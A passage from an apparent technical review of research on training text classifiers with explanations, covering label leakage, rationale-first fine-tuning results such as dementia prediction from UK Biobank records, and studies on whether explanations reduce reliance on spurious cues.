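With the new loss, two-sided reasoning beat one-sided reasoning in all six tests on other datasets, by 0.1 to 4.2 points, but was slightly worse on average on the training dataset. With the standard loss, both kinds of reasoning did worse than no reasoning. Islam and colleagues did not test the new loss without reasoning, so the small advantage over a filter that does not reason may come from the loss. The ablation scores also appear to come from single runs.

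In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) ask GPT-4o mini why a prompt is safe and, separately, why it is unsafe, and have it list the words responsible. Each question assumes a label, and one of the two assumptions is false. They keep the words only if GPT-4o mini accepts the correct assumption and rejects the false one, which excludes cases where it justifies both labels.

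A DeBERTa filter is trained to mark these words while it learns to classify prompts. At test time it receives only the prompt, so no explanation can leak the label. The large version beat a filter trained only to classify in all six tests on unfamiliar datasets, by 0.1 to 8.7 points. The smaller base version beat its counterpart in five of those six tests but did worse in all three tests on familiar datasets.

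Islam and Surdeanu also changed the training loss. Their full loss did better than a simpler one in 22 of 36 comparisons, including 17 of the 24 on unfamiliar data. In the test with the 8.7-point gain, the filter scored 68.44 with the simpler loss and 61.24 without the word labels, so most of the gain probably came from the word labels. The study's main comparisons do not show how much the opposing questions contributed, because that would require testing word labels from a single question.

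### Testing order, length and strength

When the classifier gets an argument for every possible label, it can't read the answer from the label an explanation names, provided that each argument supports its own label. The order, length, confidence and quality of the arguments can still reveal which label the explainer favors.

Randomizing the order of the two arguments during training and testing removes any link between position and verdict. If accuracy is lower than in a version ordered by the verdict, the difference is roughly what position contributed. Researchers can also swap the arguments given to a trained classifier. In CRAVE, this would only exchange the weights w₁ and w₂, so any prediction that changed would have depended on position.

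One can test whether length is a cue by predicting the label from the arguments' lengths alone. If this works better than chance, the explainer can rewrite the arguments to the same length before the classifier is retrained. A length limit like the one in Islam and colleagues' filter is not quite enough, because one argument may still be much shorter than the limit. Rewriting is safer than cutting the longer argument, because cutting may remove its conclusion.

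The confidence of the explanations needs a similar control. In one of G-Defense's examples, the argument that aspirin treats COVID-19 is hedged (it "may have a beneficial effect"), while the opposing argument is a flat statement that there is no confirmed evidence. A second model that isn't given the verdict could rewrite both in the same tone. But some of the hedging reflects weak evidence, and removing it would discard information that the classifier should use.

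Researchers can't equalize the quality of the arguments without defeating the purpose of the design, since the classifier is supposed to prefer the better argument. They could instead look at claims where the explainer's own verdict is wrong. CRAVE records that verdict for every claim, so they could compare CRAVE's accuracy on those claims with that of RoBERTa reading only the claim and evidence. CRAVE should do better even on these claims if the arguments supply useful facts, but worse if they mainly pass on the explainer's opinion.

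## Training a model to explain before it predicts

A classifier can also write its own explanation. Researchers fine-tune a language model on examples that place a rationale between the input and the label, so that the model explains each new input before it predicts. The model never sees a gold label at test time, so a leaked label can't raise its score. But the label can still leak into the training rationales, because whoever wrote them had usually seen it.

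### Written with the answer, used without it

Let x be the input, y the gold label and r the rationale. Rationale-first training tries to make this sum as large as possible for each example:

log p(r|x) + log p(y|x,r)

The first term trains the model to write the rationale from the input. The second trains it to predict the label from the input and the rationale. In the training data, r comes from an explainer with access to y, so it usually reveals y, and the model can do well on the second term by copying the rationale's conclusion. At test time, the model predicts from p(y|x,r̂), where r̂ is a rationale it generated itself. If r̂ supports the wrong label, a model that has learned to copy will predict that label. BERT's accuracy fell sharply for a similar reason when Kunz and colleagues trained it on human explanations and then tested it on GPT-2's.

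Copying also means that the model has to predict the label while writing the explanation. The first term trains the model to imitate the whole paragraph, but only a few of the words may depend on the label, and training gives those words no extra weight.

### Predicting dementia from health records

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-tuning with Synthetic Rationale Data Hurts Real-World Disease Prediction*, studied this kind of training on 42,566 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Of these, 8,802 developed dementia, and the rest were controls matched by sex and by age at the end of their records. Each record lists diagnoses, cognitive test results and lifestyle factors, with the person's age at each. Records average 17.7 entries, out of 1,167 possible ones. The model predicts whether a dementia diagnosis will follow within five years. For people who developed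 dementia, the researchers removed the last year of entries before the diagnosis.

GPT-5.4 wrote the training rationales with the correct label in its prompt. Some were free-form paragraphs of six to eight sentences, and others had three steps, the last of which had to agree with the label. The prompt prohibited outputting the label itself. In one example, about a man with epilepsy, depression and disease of the brain's blood vessels, GPT-5.4 concluded in the third step that progression to a dementia diagnosis within five years "is therefore supported". The model being trained can read the label from that sentence instead of predicting it.

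Su and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, either on labels alone or on one of the two kinds of rationale followed by the label. They varied the amount of training data, the learning rate and the method of generating text, which gave 504 configurations. They tested every configuration on the same 853 people.

Their main measure was ROC-AUC, which shows how well a model ranks people by risk:

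ROC-AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the model's score for a randomly chosen person who developed dementia, and S⁻ is its score for a randomly chosen control. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every future case scores higher than every control. The score is the probability the model gives to "dementia" when it outputs the label.

| Training target | Mean ROC-AUC | Best ROC-AUC | Gain from ten times as much data |
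|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 | +0.065 |
| Free-form rationale, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 | +0.030 |
| Three steps, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 | +0.005 |

Even the best rationale-first configuration scored below the median label-only one (0.755). Qwen3-8B, which its developers built for reasoning, scored higher than the other model after label-only training (0.750 vs. 0.719) but lower after training on free-form rationales (0.587 vs. 0.620).

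The reported p-values, as small as 10⁻⁵⁶, overstate the certainty of the result. The 504 configurations come from 72 trained models, each run with seven methods of generating text, so they are far from independent. But the gap is large and consistent. When the models always output their most likely next token, label-only training averaged about 0.77, and the overall averages imply about 0.63 for the two rationale formats.

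### Moving the label to the front

In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, Su and colleagues blamed a conflict between writing plausible medical stories and learning to tell future cases from controls. In October, they added an experiment to test the effect of order. They kept the same rationales but put the label first, so the model predicts before it explains.

Performance recovered when the label came before the rationale. For one of the two base models, ROC-AUC was 0.782 with label-only training, 0.738 with the rationale first and 0.814 with the label first. With 853 test participants, an ROC-AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the label-first model's lead of 0.032 over label-only training could be chance and doesn't prove that rationales help. The difference of 0.076 between the two orders is harder to attribute to chance.

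The experiment shows that training on these rationales did not by itself damage the model. Its predictions were worse when they came after the rationale than when they came before it. Both orders contain the same text, so the text's quality and length can't explain the difference.

Comparing the two orders does not establish why order matters, because changing the order changes two things at once. A rationale-first model learns to predict the label after seeing a rationale that reveals it, but in use it must rely on the rationale it generates. A label-first model avoids both problems. Training a rationale-first model on rationales written without access to the label would help separate them, since the order would stay the same.

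### Accurate rationales that may not discriminate

A rationale can be medically sound but of little use for prediction. High blood pressure is a risk factor for dementia, for example, but a model learns little from a rationale that mentions it if the matched controls have high blood pressure about as often. Su and colleagues offer this as part of their explanation, and it could be true alongside the mismatch between training and use.

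The errors of their best models fit this account. The label-only model gave much higher scores to people with delirium, Parkinson's disease or disease of the brain's blood vessels, all of which were far more common among people who later developed dementia. The free-form model also responded to some of these, but it gave weight to corneal disorders, lung disease and duodenal ulcers, which seem more like signs of poor general health. The label-only model raised 26 false alarms and missed 98 of the 189 cases, while the free-form model raised 86 and missed 112. The free-form model made 198 errors in total, more than the 189 it would have made by always predicting no dementia.

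Some of the missed cases had diabetes, depression and other warning signs, but the model predicted no dementia because the record contained no dementia code. The record could not have contained one, since the task is to predict a person's first dementia code. An explanation of why someone stayed healthy might naturally mention that the code is absent, but it is also absent from the earlier records of everyone who later developed dementia.

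A clinical expert rated a sample of the training rationales but would not necessarily have caught this. The average scores for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and faithfulness to the record ranged from 7.0 to 8.7, apparently out of ten. Although they come from one person, these ratings make gross errors in the rationales an unlikely cause of the poor results. They don't measure whether the evidence cited in a rationale distinguishes future cases from controls.

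Su and colleagues also put five worked examples in the prompts of untrained models, each with a record, a rationale and a probability. Mean ROC-AUC was 0.648, compared with 0.563 when the prompt asked for reasoning but gave no examples and 0.552 when it asked only for a probability. The examples also raised the share of explanations mentioning neurological signs or delirium from 13% to 80%.

The researchers take this as evidence that the rationales contain useful guidance, but the evidence is weak because the baseline prompts had no examples, and records with probabilities alone might have helped as much. The result does show that writing an explanation first does not necessarily lower performance in a model that has not been trained to imitate such explanations, though 0.648 is well below the average for label-only training.

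### One rationale commits the model

Part of the loss may arise because ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and writing an explanation for one label first can push the model's scores toward 0 or 1. If one patient has a 10% risk of dementia and another a 40% risk, a label-only model that has learned these risks scores them 0.10 and 0.40 and ranks them correctly. A rationale-first model that has learned the same risks might write a high-risk explanation for the first patient 10% of the time and for the second 40% of the time. If its prediction then always matches its explanation, its scores will be close to 0 or 1, and it will rank this pair correctly only 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Always choosing the likelier explanation would not fix this, because both patients would then receive a low-risk explanation and nearly the same score.

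In this example the model has learned the risks perfectly, but writing a rationale before each prediction hides them. Averaging its scores over many rationales per patient would recover the ranking. If the same were done with Su and colleagues' models, any remaining gap would have to come from what the models had learned. The order experiment can't show whether the gap comes from learning, because a label-first model also predicts before any rationale has committed it to an answer.

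Su and colleagues repeated the comparison for heart disease and stroke, using Qwen3-8B, free-form rationales and a single training run, and found that which model did better depended on the measure. The label-only model again had the higher ROC-AUC, 0.669 to 0.632, but at the usual threshold it identified only 5 of the 171 cases and had an F1 score of 0.056. The rationale-first model identified 21 cases and had an F1 score of 0.181, but it also raised about 40 false alarms, against two or three for the label-only model. The rationale-first model predicted disease more often but was no better at ranking people by risk. A single run with a ROC-AUC difference of 0.037 is slight evidence that the dementia result extends to other diseases.

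### Blank text of the same length

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* gives stronger evidence that the problem extends beyond dementia. The study trained Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks, with and without GPT-3.5 rationales before the answer, and accuracy was lower with rationales on 11 of them. At test time the model wrote ten rationales for each question and the study used the most frequent answer, so a single poor sample probably didn't cause the drops.

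A control experiment then tested whether the content of the rationales caused the harm. On three tasks where rationales had lowered accuracy, the study replaced each one with a string of placeholder tokens as long as the task's average rationale: 55 tokens for a task about word meanings, 38 for one about matching questions and 32 for one about what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy returned to about the level of label-only training. The loss must therefore have come from having to write meaningful text and then rely on it, because the placeholders also delayed the answer and added computation.

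Blank text is also much easier to learn. After a little training, the model can reproduce the placeholders perfectly, and nearly everything it still has to learn concerns the label. With a real rationale, the model has to keep learning both the rationale and the label throughout training. The control therefore can't show whether the rationale's content misled the model at test time or interfered with learning the label during training.

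A review of 100 errors on questions that the label-only model had answered correctly suggests that misleading content was at least part of the problem. The rationale was illogical in 57% of these errors, missed the point in 18% and only restated the question in 23%. In one case, a news item reported that the computer company Sun Microsystems had postponed a conference. The rationale focused on the company's decision and concluded that the topic was business, but the gold label was science and technology. The answer contradicted the rationale in only 2% of the errors, so the model nearly always followed its explanation.

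GPT-3.5 was not given the gold labels, but they still influenced the training data because the study kept only rationales that reached the correct answer. It allowed up to ten attempts at each question, and when there are only two possible answers, those attempts will often include a poor argument that reaches the right one. The model therefore trained only on explanations that led to the correct answer, so it had no examples from which to learn when to disregard one.

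### Long rationales and short labels

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on competition between the rationale and the label. They collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as topic classification and reading comprehension, then gave a large model the gold labels and had it write more than 250,000 rationales. They then trained Qwen1.5 models of several sizes.

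Training normally minimizes the average error over all the tokens a model should output. If a rationale has 98 tokens and the label has two, the label receives 2% of the weight. To correct this, Shi and colleagues split each example in two, one with the label as the target output and the other with the rationale. They averaged the error separately for each and added the two averages, which gave labels and rationales equal weight. They also tried the split examples with a single pooled average.

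The table shows average scores on five tasks. Except in the second row, the models give the label without writing a rationale first.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Split examples, pooled average | 70.47 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
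| Split examples, separate averages | 77.03 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

Putting the label first recovered only half to two thirds of the drop here, whereas on dementia it recovered all of it. Misleading rationales at test time can't explain the rest, because these models answered before writing their rationales. The label's low weight in training is a plausible cause, since only the version with separate averages beat label-only training at every size. Its advantage was 3.6 points for the smallest model but no more than 0.4 for the two larger ones in the table.

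The study also separates how a model is trained from how it answers, which the dementia experiment changed together. Models trained on split examples can answer directly or explain first, so Shi and colleagues tested the same trained model both ways. With separate averages, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.81 when it answered directly and 81.81 when it wrote a rationale first. Because the training was the same, the seven-point loss came entirely from writing the rationale first. The loss was 11.5 points for the smallest model and 3.7 for the largest, so models that wrote better rationales lost less by relying on them.

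Annotators examined 400 cases in which this model was right when it answered directly and wrong when it explained first. Most errors came from misunderstanding part of the text, and few from faulty logic. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model relies on a few key phrases when it answers directly, but goes through the whole text when it explains, which gives it more chances to misread something.

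### Harmful combinations of images and text

A similar problem arises in content moderation. In *MuPHI* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), the task is to detect posts whose image and caption are harmless separately but harmful together. The researchers had several models write rationales with the gold label in their prompts, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to produce a rationale and then a verdict. They did this for their own dataset, also called MuPHI, and for three meme datasets: Facebook Hateful Memes, Harm-C (on COVID-19) and Harm-P (on politics).

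The paper gives inconsistent macro F1 scores for label-only training. In the October 2026 revision, the scores in the table differ from those in the accompanying text, and an earlier version has higher scores for the three meme collections.

| Dataset | Label only, table | Label only, text | Label only, earlier version | Rationale and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 90.0 | 88.4 | – | 78.4 |
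| Facebook Hateful Memes | 60.4 | – | 73.7 | 61.9 |
| Harm-C | 74.2 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Harm-P | 66.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 54.3 |

Rationales lowered the score on MuPHI, Harm-C and Harm-P, whichever baseline is correct. On Harm-C, the score with rationales was worse than random guessing. On Facebook Hateful Memes, rationales appeared to raise the score by 1.5 points, but against the earlier baseline of 73.7 they would have lowered it by almost 12. The size of these effects is uncertain, and MuPHI's test set has only 96 posts.

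One failure shows a model that has learned the format of an explanation but not how to interpret the post. The image shows a printer producing $100 bills, with the caption "look like a million bucks". The model described both correctly in the prescribed format, but it interpreted them together as a message of financial empowerment, missed the reference to counterfeiting and called the post benign.

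Saha and colleagues had more success when the model learned from its own explanations. They first trained it on labels alone. It then wrote eight explanations for each post, each with a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewarded the correct verdicts. A second language model, which was given neither the image nor the gold label, added reward for explanations that connected the image to the text and supported their verdict. This removes the mismatch, because each verdict in training follows an explanation that the model wrote itself and that may be wrong.

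The scores were 96.9 on MuPHI, 78.5 on Facebook Hateful Memes, 77.0 on Harm-C and 67.7 on Harm-P. All four are higher than the label-only scores in the revision's table, and 13 to 39 points higher than the scores from training on ready-made rationales. But measured against the baselines in the text, the method would score lower than label-only training on both Harm-C and Harm-P. The method also included a second stage of training that the label-only models did not. The safest conclusion is that rewarding a model's own explanations avoids most of the harm done by training on ready-made ones.

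### Where training on rationales helps

The largest gains come from mathematics. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four sets of word problems, including about 51 points on the best known, GSM8K. They also helped on two sets of school science questions. A word problem often takes several calculations, which a small model can't do in one step, and writing out each calculation makes the next one easier. Filtering rationales by whether they reach the correct answer is also safer in mathematics, because a bad argument rarely produces the right number by luck.

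The study attributes the pattern to task difficulty. Rationales helped more on tasks where label-only training was less accurate, with a correlation of about 0.93. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a low baseline leaves more room to improve and the gain is measured from that same baseline.

Difficulty is also too broad an explanation for the dementia results. Dementia is hard to predict mostly because the records, unlike a word problem, don't contain everything needed to determine the answer. Writing out more steps can't remove that uncertainty.

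Rationales can also help with tasks a model has not trained on. Shi and colleagues trained models on all their tasks except one and tested them on that one. Adding rationales, with separate averages, raised the mean score over four such tasks from 35.8 to 43.9 for the smallest model, from 58.0 to 62.2 for a 1.8-billion-parameter model and from 73.2 to 74.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from a single run, so the last gain may not be reliable.

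These models answered directly, without being given a rationale or writing one first. They had no explanation to copy a label from, so the improvement must have come from what they learned in training. The explainer had seen the gold labels, but this did no harm because the models were already being trained on the same labels.

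## Evidence that explanations reduce reliance on spurious cues

A classifier can learn shortcuts from its input as well as from explanations. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but is not a reason for it. In SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" correlates with the contradiction label. Explanations usually describe what a text means, so training on them may direct a model toward features that people consider relevant.

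In the main experiments on this idea, the model trained with explanations and the model trained on labels alone receive the same input at test time. That input includes no explanation of the test item, so label leakage can't produce a gain.

### Planting a cue that fails at test time

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested GPT-3 on four binary classification tasks: choosing the more sensible of two sentences (ComVE), judging whether a claim is true (CREAK), judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis (e-SNLI) and judging whether a social media post is offensive (SBIC).

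They planted each cue by selecting examples. Of the 1,000 training examples, 500 had the positive label and contained the cue, and 500 had the negative label and did not. A model could therefore get every training example right from the cue alone. The 500 test examples came from the original data, where this link did not exist. There were four cues:

- the text is longer than the median;
- its first verb is in the present tense;
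- its first noun is plural;
- it falls into one of two clusters that an algorithm formed from numerical representations of the texts, a cue that people would struggle to notice.

One copy of GPT-3 learned to output only the label, and another learned to output a human-written explanation followed by the label. At test time, the second copy wrote its own explanations. Ludan and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on examples with no planted cue, and measured how far accuracy dropped when the cue was added. The table shows accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model, Davinci, averaged over the four cues. The drops are rounded separately.

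| Task | Label only: no cue | Planted cue | Drop | With explanations: no cue | Planted cue | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0% | 91.9% | 5.1 | 95.6% | 91.7% | 3.9 |
| CREAK | 84.2% | 69.1% | 15.1 | 85.0% | 79.1% | 6.0 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6% | 71.4% | 20.3 | 89.2% | 84.4% | 4.9 |
| SBIC | 79.0% | 67.9% | 11.2 | 75.0% | 70.4% | 4.7 |

Explanations helped most on e-SNLI and CREAK. They also reduced the correlation between the model's predictions and the spurious cue. On e-SNLI, it fell from 0.49 to 0.18, where 1 would mean that the prediction always matched the cue. The paper reports a similar fall on SBIC, from 0.363 to 0.161, but the correlations it lists for individual cues fall only from 0.37 to 0.29 on average, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

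A smaller drop is not always an advantage, because accuracy may have started lower. On ComVE, the model trained with explanations had a smaller drop but was no more accurate when the cue was present. In an extreme case, explanations reduced T5-base's drop on e-SNLI from 18.5 to 10.5 points. However, its accuracy with the planted cue was only 45.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 68.2% for the label-only version.

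The next table therefore compares accuracy directly. It shows how many points explanations added or removed, averaged over the four tasks and calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Parameters | Change with a planted cue | Change without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | +6.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13 billion | +8.4 | −5.1 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 billion | +5.1 | −6.4 |
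| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 billion | +1.8 | −13.2 |
| T5-base | 220 million | −12.3 | −19.0 |

The drops in accuracy without a spurious cue resemble those in other experiments that trained models to explain before predicting. These drops are smaller for larger models, which Ludan and colleagues suggest is because larger models write better explanations.

The planted cues were also much more reliable than most natural ones are likely to be. When the researchers weakened the cluster cue on e-SNLI, training with explanations beat label-only training only when the correlation between cue and label exceeded about 0.8. With a perfect cue, explanations helped more as the training set grew. On ComVE and SBIC, with the length and tense cues, label-only training was ahead by 1.0 point on average with 1,000 examples, but explanations were ahead by 8.4 points with 4,000. None of the extra examples contradicted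 the cue, so they could only strengthen the label-only model's reliance on it.

The content of the explanations mattered. Training with explanations taken from other examples with the same label added 2.85 points on CREAK and e-SNLI, compared with 10.25 for the correct explanations. Explanations that GPT-3 wrote for the training examples, with the gold label in its prompt, also helped. They raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. Using the gold label this way is legitimate because none of these explanations appeared in the test inputs.

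Explanations may reduce reliance on a planted cue because the cue predicts the label but not the words of the explanation. In one ComVE example, a woman puts on a snowsuit in hot weather, and the explanation is that snowsuits are too thick for the heat. A model can't learn to write that from a cue like the length of the text. If it then bases its label on its own explanation, the cue has less direct influence on the answer. Relying on its own explanation also harms a model when that explanation is wrong, and the cue can still mislead the model by leading it to write an explanation for the wrong label.

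### Cues that were already in the data

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied cues that occur naturally in SNLI and CommonsenseQA. They trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters to give the label first and then the explanation, so the extra computation used to write the explanation can't account for any gain. The training data also included a copy of each example without its explanation.

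The cues were words statistically associated with a label in the training data. The hard pairs were 333 SNLI test pairs in which these cues pointed to the wrong label. The table shows how explanations changed accuracy on the hard pairs, in percentage points averaged over five runs. A dash means the change was within its standard error.

| Model | 1,000 training pairs | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
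|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| BART-large | +2.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 medium | +3.6 | +1.3 | −1.4 | – |
| GPT-2 large | +3.6 | – | −2.0 | – |
| T5-base | – | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| T5-large | – | – | – | – |

Explanations helped four of the six models when training data was scarce. With 50,000 training pairs, they made four models worse, including BART-base and T5-base, which also did worse with 10,000. The effects are modest, since one point on this test is only about three pairs. Within each model family, the larger model generally benefited more or lost less. On CommonsenseQA, most changes on the hard questions were too small to distinguish from chance.

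More data may have had opposite effects in the two studies because the cues differed in strength. In SNLI, a larger sample contains more pairs that contradict any given cue, so a model can learn from the labels alone that the cue is unreliable. Ludan's training sets contained no such examples. This is a conjecture, since the studies also used different models and put the explanation in different places.

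The effect also depended on the kind of explanation. With 1,000 training questions, ECQA's reasons for the correct option raised BART-large's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 2.2 points, while its reasons against the other options lowered it by 4.1. Combining the two kinds lowered it by 2.3. The harmful explanations were longer, but cutting them to the maximum length used for the helpful ones did not remove the loss. Ross and colleagues suggest that an explanation is more useful when its subject is closer to the correct answer.

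### Adversarial inference tests

Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) report the largest gains on natural data in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?* They fine-tuned T5-3B and T0, a related 11-billion-parameter model, on a third of the training data from e-SNLI and Adversarial NLI (ANLI). People wrote the ANLI examples over three rounds, each time looking for pairs that an existing model would misclassify. As in Ross's study, the models gave the label before the explanation.

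| Test | T5-3B, label only | T5-3B, with explanations | T0, label only | T0, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 74.9% | 81.8% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 58.9% | 72.5% | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 57.9% | 74.8% | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Counterfactual NLI | 79.3% | 88.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| HANS, word overlap | 94.2% | 94.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% |
| HANS, subsequence | 46.3% | 30.3% | 20.5% | 37.9% |
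| HANS, constituent | 38.6% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 53.9% |

Counterfactual NLI consists of SNLI pairs that people edited to change the correct label, so a cue that remains after the edit now suggests the wrong label. The nine-point gain for T5-3B is good evidence that explanations made it rely less on such cues, because the models had not trained on edited pairs. T0 gained only about one point.

HANS tests whether a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. For example, "The dog chased the cat" does not entail "The cat chased the dog", although both use the same words. Explanations made T5-3B much worse on two of the three parts of HANS and T0 much better on the same two. Ross and colleagues also found that explanations generally lowered the T5 models' accuracy on HANS. A model can therefore become less sensitive to one kind of cue and more sensitive to another.

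Kavumba and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that their explanation-trained models no longer rely on superficial cues. In one test, they removed the premise, so any accuracy above chance had to come from cues in the hypothesis. The label-only model scored 63.7% and the explanation-trained model 33.1%. But a model that always gave the same label when the premise was missing would also score about 33%, and it might still use the cues when the premise is present.

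They also report that explanations weaken the statistical association between words in the hypothesis and the output. They calculated this from the training data, not from the model's predictions, so it can't show what the model relies on. The benchmark results are better evidence, but the results on HANS are mixed.

### Retrieving explanations of other examples

An explanation can also serve as an input without revealing the label of the item being classified. Hase and Bansal retrieved explanations of other training examples that seemed relevant to the new input. They never retrieved an example's own explanation, even during training, so the classifier had no chance to learn to copy its label. The prediction is a weighted average over the retrieved explanations:

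p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,e) · p(e|x), summed over the k highest-ranked explanations e

Here p(e|x) is the weight the retrieval model assigns to explanation e for input x, and p(y|x,e) is the classifier's probability for label y given x and e. The researchers could also combine several explanations into one passage before this step.

They first built an artificial task in which explanations should help. Each input was a list of numbers, and the label depended on which of two numbers appeared more often. A code at the start of the list determined which two numbers to count, and the explanations gave the meaning of the code. With 5,000 training examples, retrieving explanations raised RoBERTa's accuracy from about 62% to more than 98%. Without explanations, accuracy reached only 87% even with ten times as many examples.

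From variations on this task, Hase and Bansal derived six conditions for retrieved explanations to be useful:

1. The explanation makes some relevant fact or instruction easier to infer than it is from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature, such as the topic, links new inputs to suitable explanations.
3. Explanations of some examples are relevant to others.
4. The classifier knows, or can learn, how to interpret the explanations.
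5. The classifier is reasonably good before training of the retrieval model starts.
6. The retrieval model is reasonably good before training of the classifier starts.

They then tried the method on e-SNLI and on two datasets about relations between parts of a sentence, TACRED and SemEval. In one TACRED example, the relation is marriage, and the explanation is that the phrase "'s husband" occurs between the two names.

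| Dataset, full training set | No explanations | Retrieved explanations |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.06% | 91.41% |
| TACRED | 88.29% | 88.59% |
| SemEval | 76.94% | 76.91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and neither are those with smaller training sets, which ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points. By comparison, doubling the TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples added 1.28 points. Hase and Bansal believe that at least one of their conditions failed on these datasets but could not determine which. TACRED had only 169 explanations and SemEval 203, which may have been too few. That can't be the reason on e-SNLI, where every training pair had an explanation.

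The researchers also used the artificial task to test directly whether explanations can separate a real cause from a spurious cue. They arranged the training data so that a second pair of numbers always gave the same answer as the pair that determined the label. Explanations did not teach RoBERTa which pair to use, even when they named only the correct one. Accuracy on test data, where the two pairs often disagreed, was about 75%, roughly what a model would score by predicting "yes" whenever either pair supported it.

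This seems to conflict with Ludan's results, in which explanations helped against perfect cues. The fourth condition could explain the difference. GPT-3 had learned English before its fine-tuning and could use the meaning of the explanations, whereas Hase and Bansal's explanations were strings of numbers that RoBERTa had to learn to interpret from the same ambiguous examples.

### Directing attention to random words

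Some explanations are just highlighted words in the input. Researchers can use these in training to guide a model's attention weights, which affect how much information it takes from each word. Guidance adds a second term to the training loss:

L = L_c + λ · L_r

L_c is the usual classification error, L_r measures how much the model's attention differs from the human highlights, and λ sets the weight of L_r. The model receives no highlights at test time.

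Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a control that earlier studies had lacked. They guided the model's attention to random words in each training text instead of the words people had highlighted. They selected the same number of words and avoided the highlighted ones where possible. They tested BERT and DeBERTa on sentiment, hate speech and stance toward a topic. Random words often improved performance about as much as human highlights, on both familiar and new kinds of text.

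They attribute the gains mostly to noise that makes it harder for a model to memorize its training data. To check this, they trained models on randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorized. The unguided models soon began to overfit. Guidance hindered overfitting about equally whether the words were random or human-selected.

The exception was a strong planted cue. The researchers changed the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. The table shows BERT's macro F1 with mean squared error, one of the five guidance losses, on reviews with their original punctuation and on reviews with the cue reversed.

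| Attention guided to | Original reviews, cue in 25% of training | Original reviews, cue in 75% | Reversed cue, 25% | Reversed cue, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Human highlights | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

When most training reviews contained the cue, guidance from human highlights preserved much of BERT's ability to classify ordinary reviews, while guidance from random words did almost nothing. The random words excluded exclamation and question marks, so directing attention away from the cue was not enough. But guidance did not stop BERT from using the cue, and it still got nearly every review wrong when the cue was reversed. DeBERTa did better on reversed reviews. With a different loss (mean absolute error) and the cue in 75% of training reviews, it scored 0.05 without guidance, 0.20 with random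 words and 0.37 with human highlights.

### Whether plausible words cause the gains

Even when guidance improves a model's results on new kinds of text, the model may not rely more on the highlighted words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a sentiment classifier on short excerpts from film reviews and tested it on other review collections. They measured its reliance on words in several ways, including methods not used in the guidance.

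Guiding the attention in the model's top layer raised average macro F1 on all four new collections, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. The chance that a highlighted word ranked above another word by that layer's attention rose from 35.6% to 78.6%. But measures that trace influence through the whole model changed little, and one stayed at about 58%. Training apparently reduced the loss by changing top-layer attention, without changing much about how the model reached its answers.

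The researchers then forced the model to rely on the highlighted words by requiring close agreement with them across all its layers. This time the independent measures rose too, one of them from 57.5% to 81.3%, but performance fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points on every new collection. Greater reliance on words that people consider relevant therefore does not seem to have caused the original gains. Ferreira and colleagues note that much of the average improvement came from fewer bad training runs, which would also fit the noise account. They tested only one model and one task, and a highlight may leave out context that the classifier needs.

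The benefits also vary between models and tasks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared four models on six datasets, again using highlights only in training. The highlights sometimes improved classification across domains, notably for BERT. Highlights that contained enough information for a model to predict the label from them alone were no more helpful in training than others, so the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the highlights is a poor guide to how much a model will learn from them.

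### What survives the controls

The strongest remaining evidence comes from training sets in which a cue almost perfectly predicts the label. In that setting, GPT-3 did better with relevant explanations than with mismatched ones, and BERT usually did better with human highlights than with random words. Noise, extra training text, or a label leaked at test time can't explain these differences.

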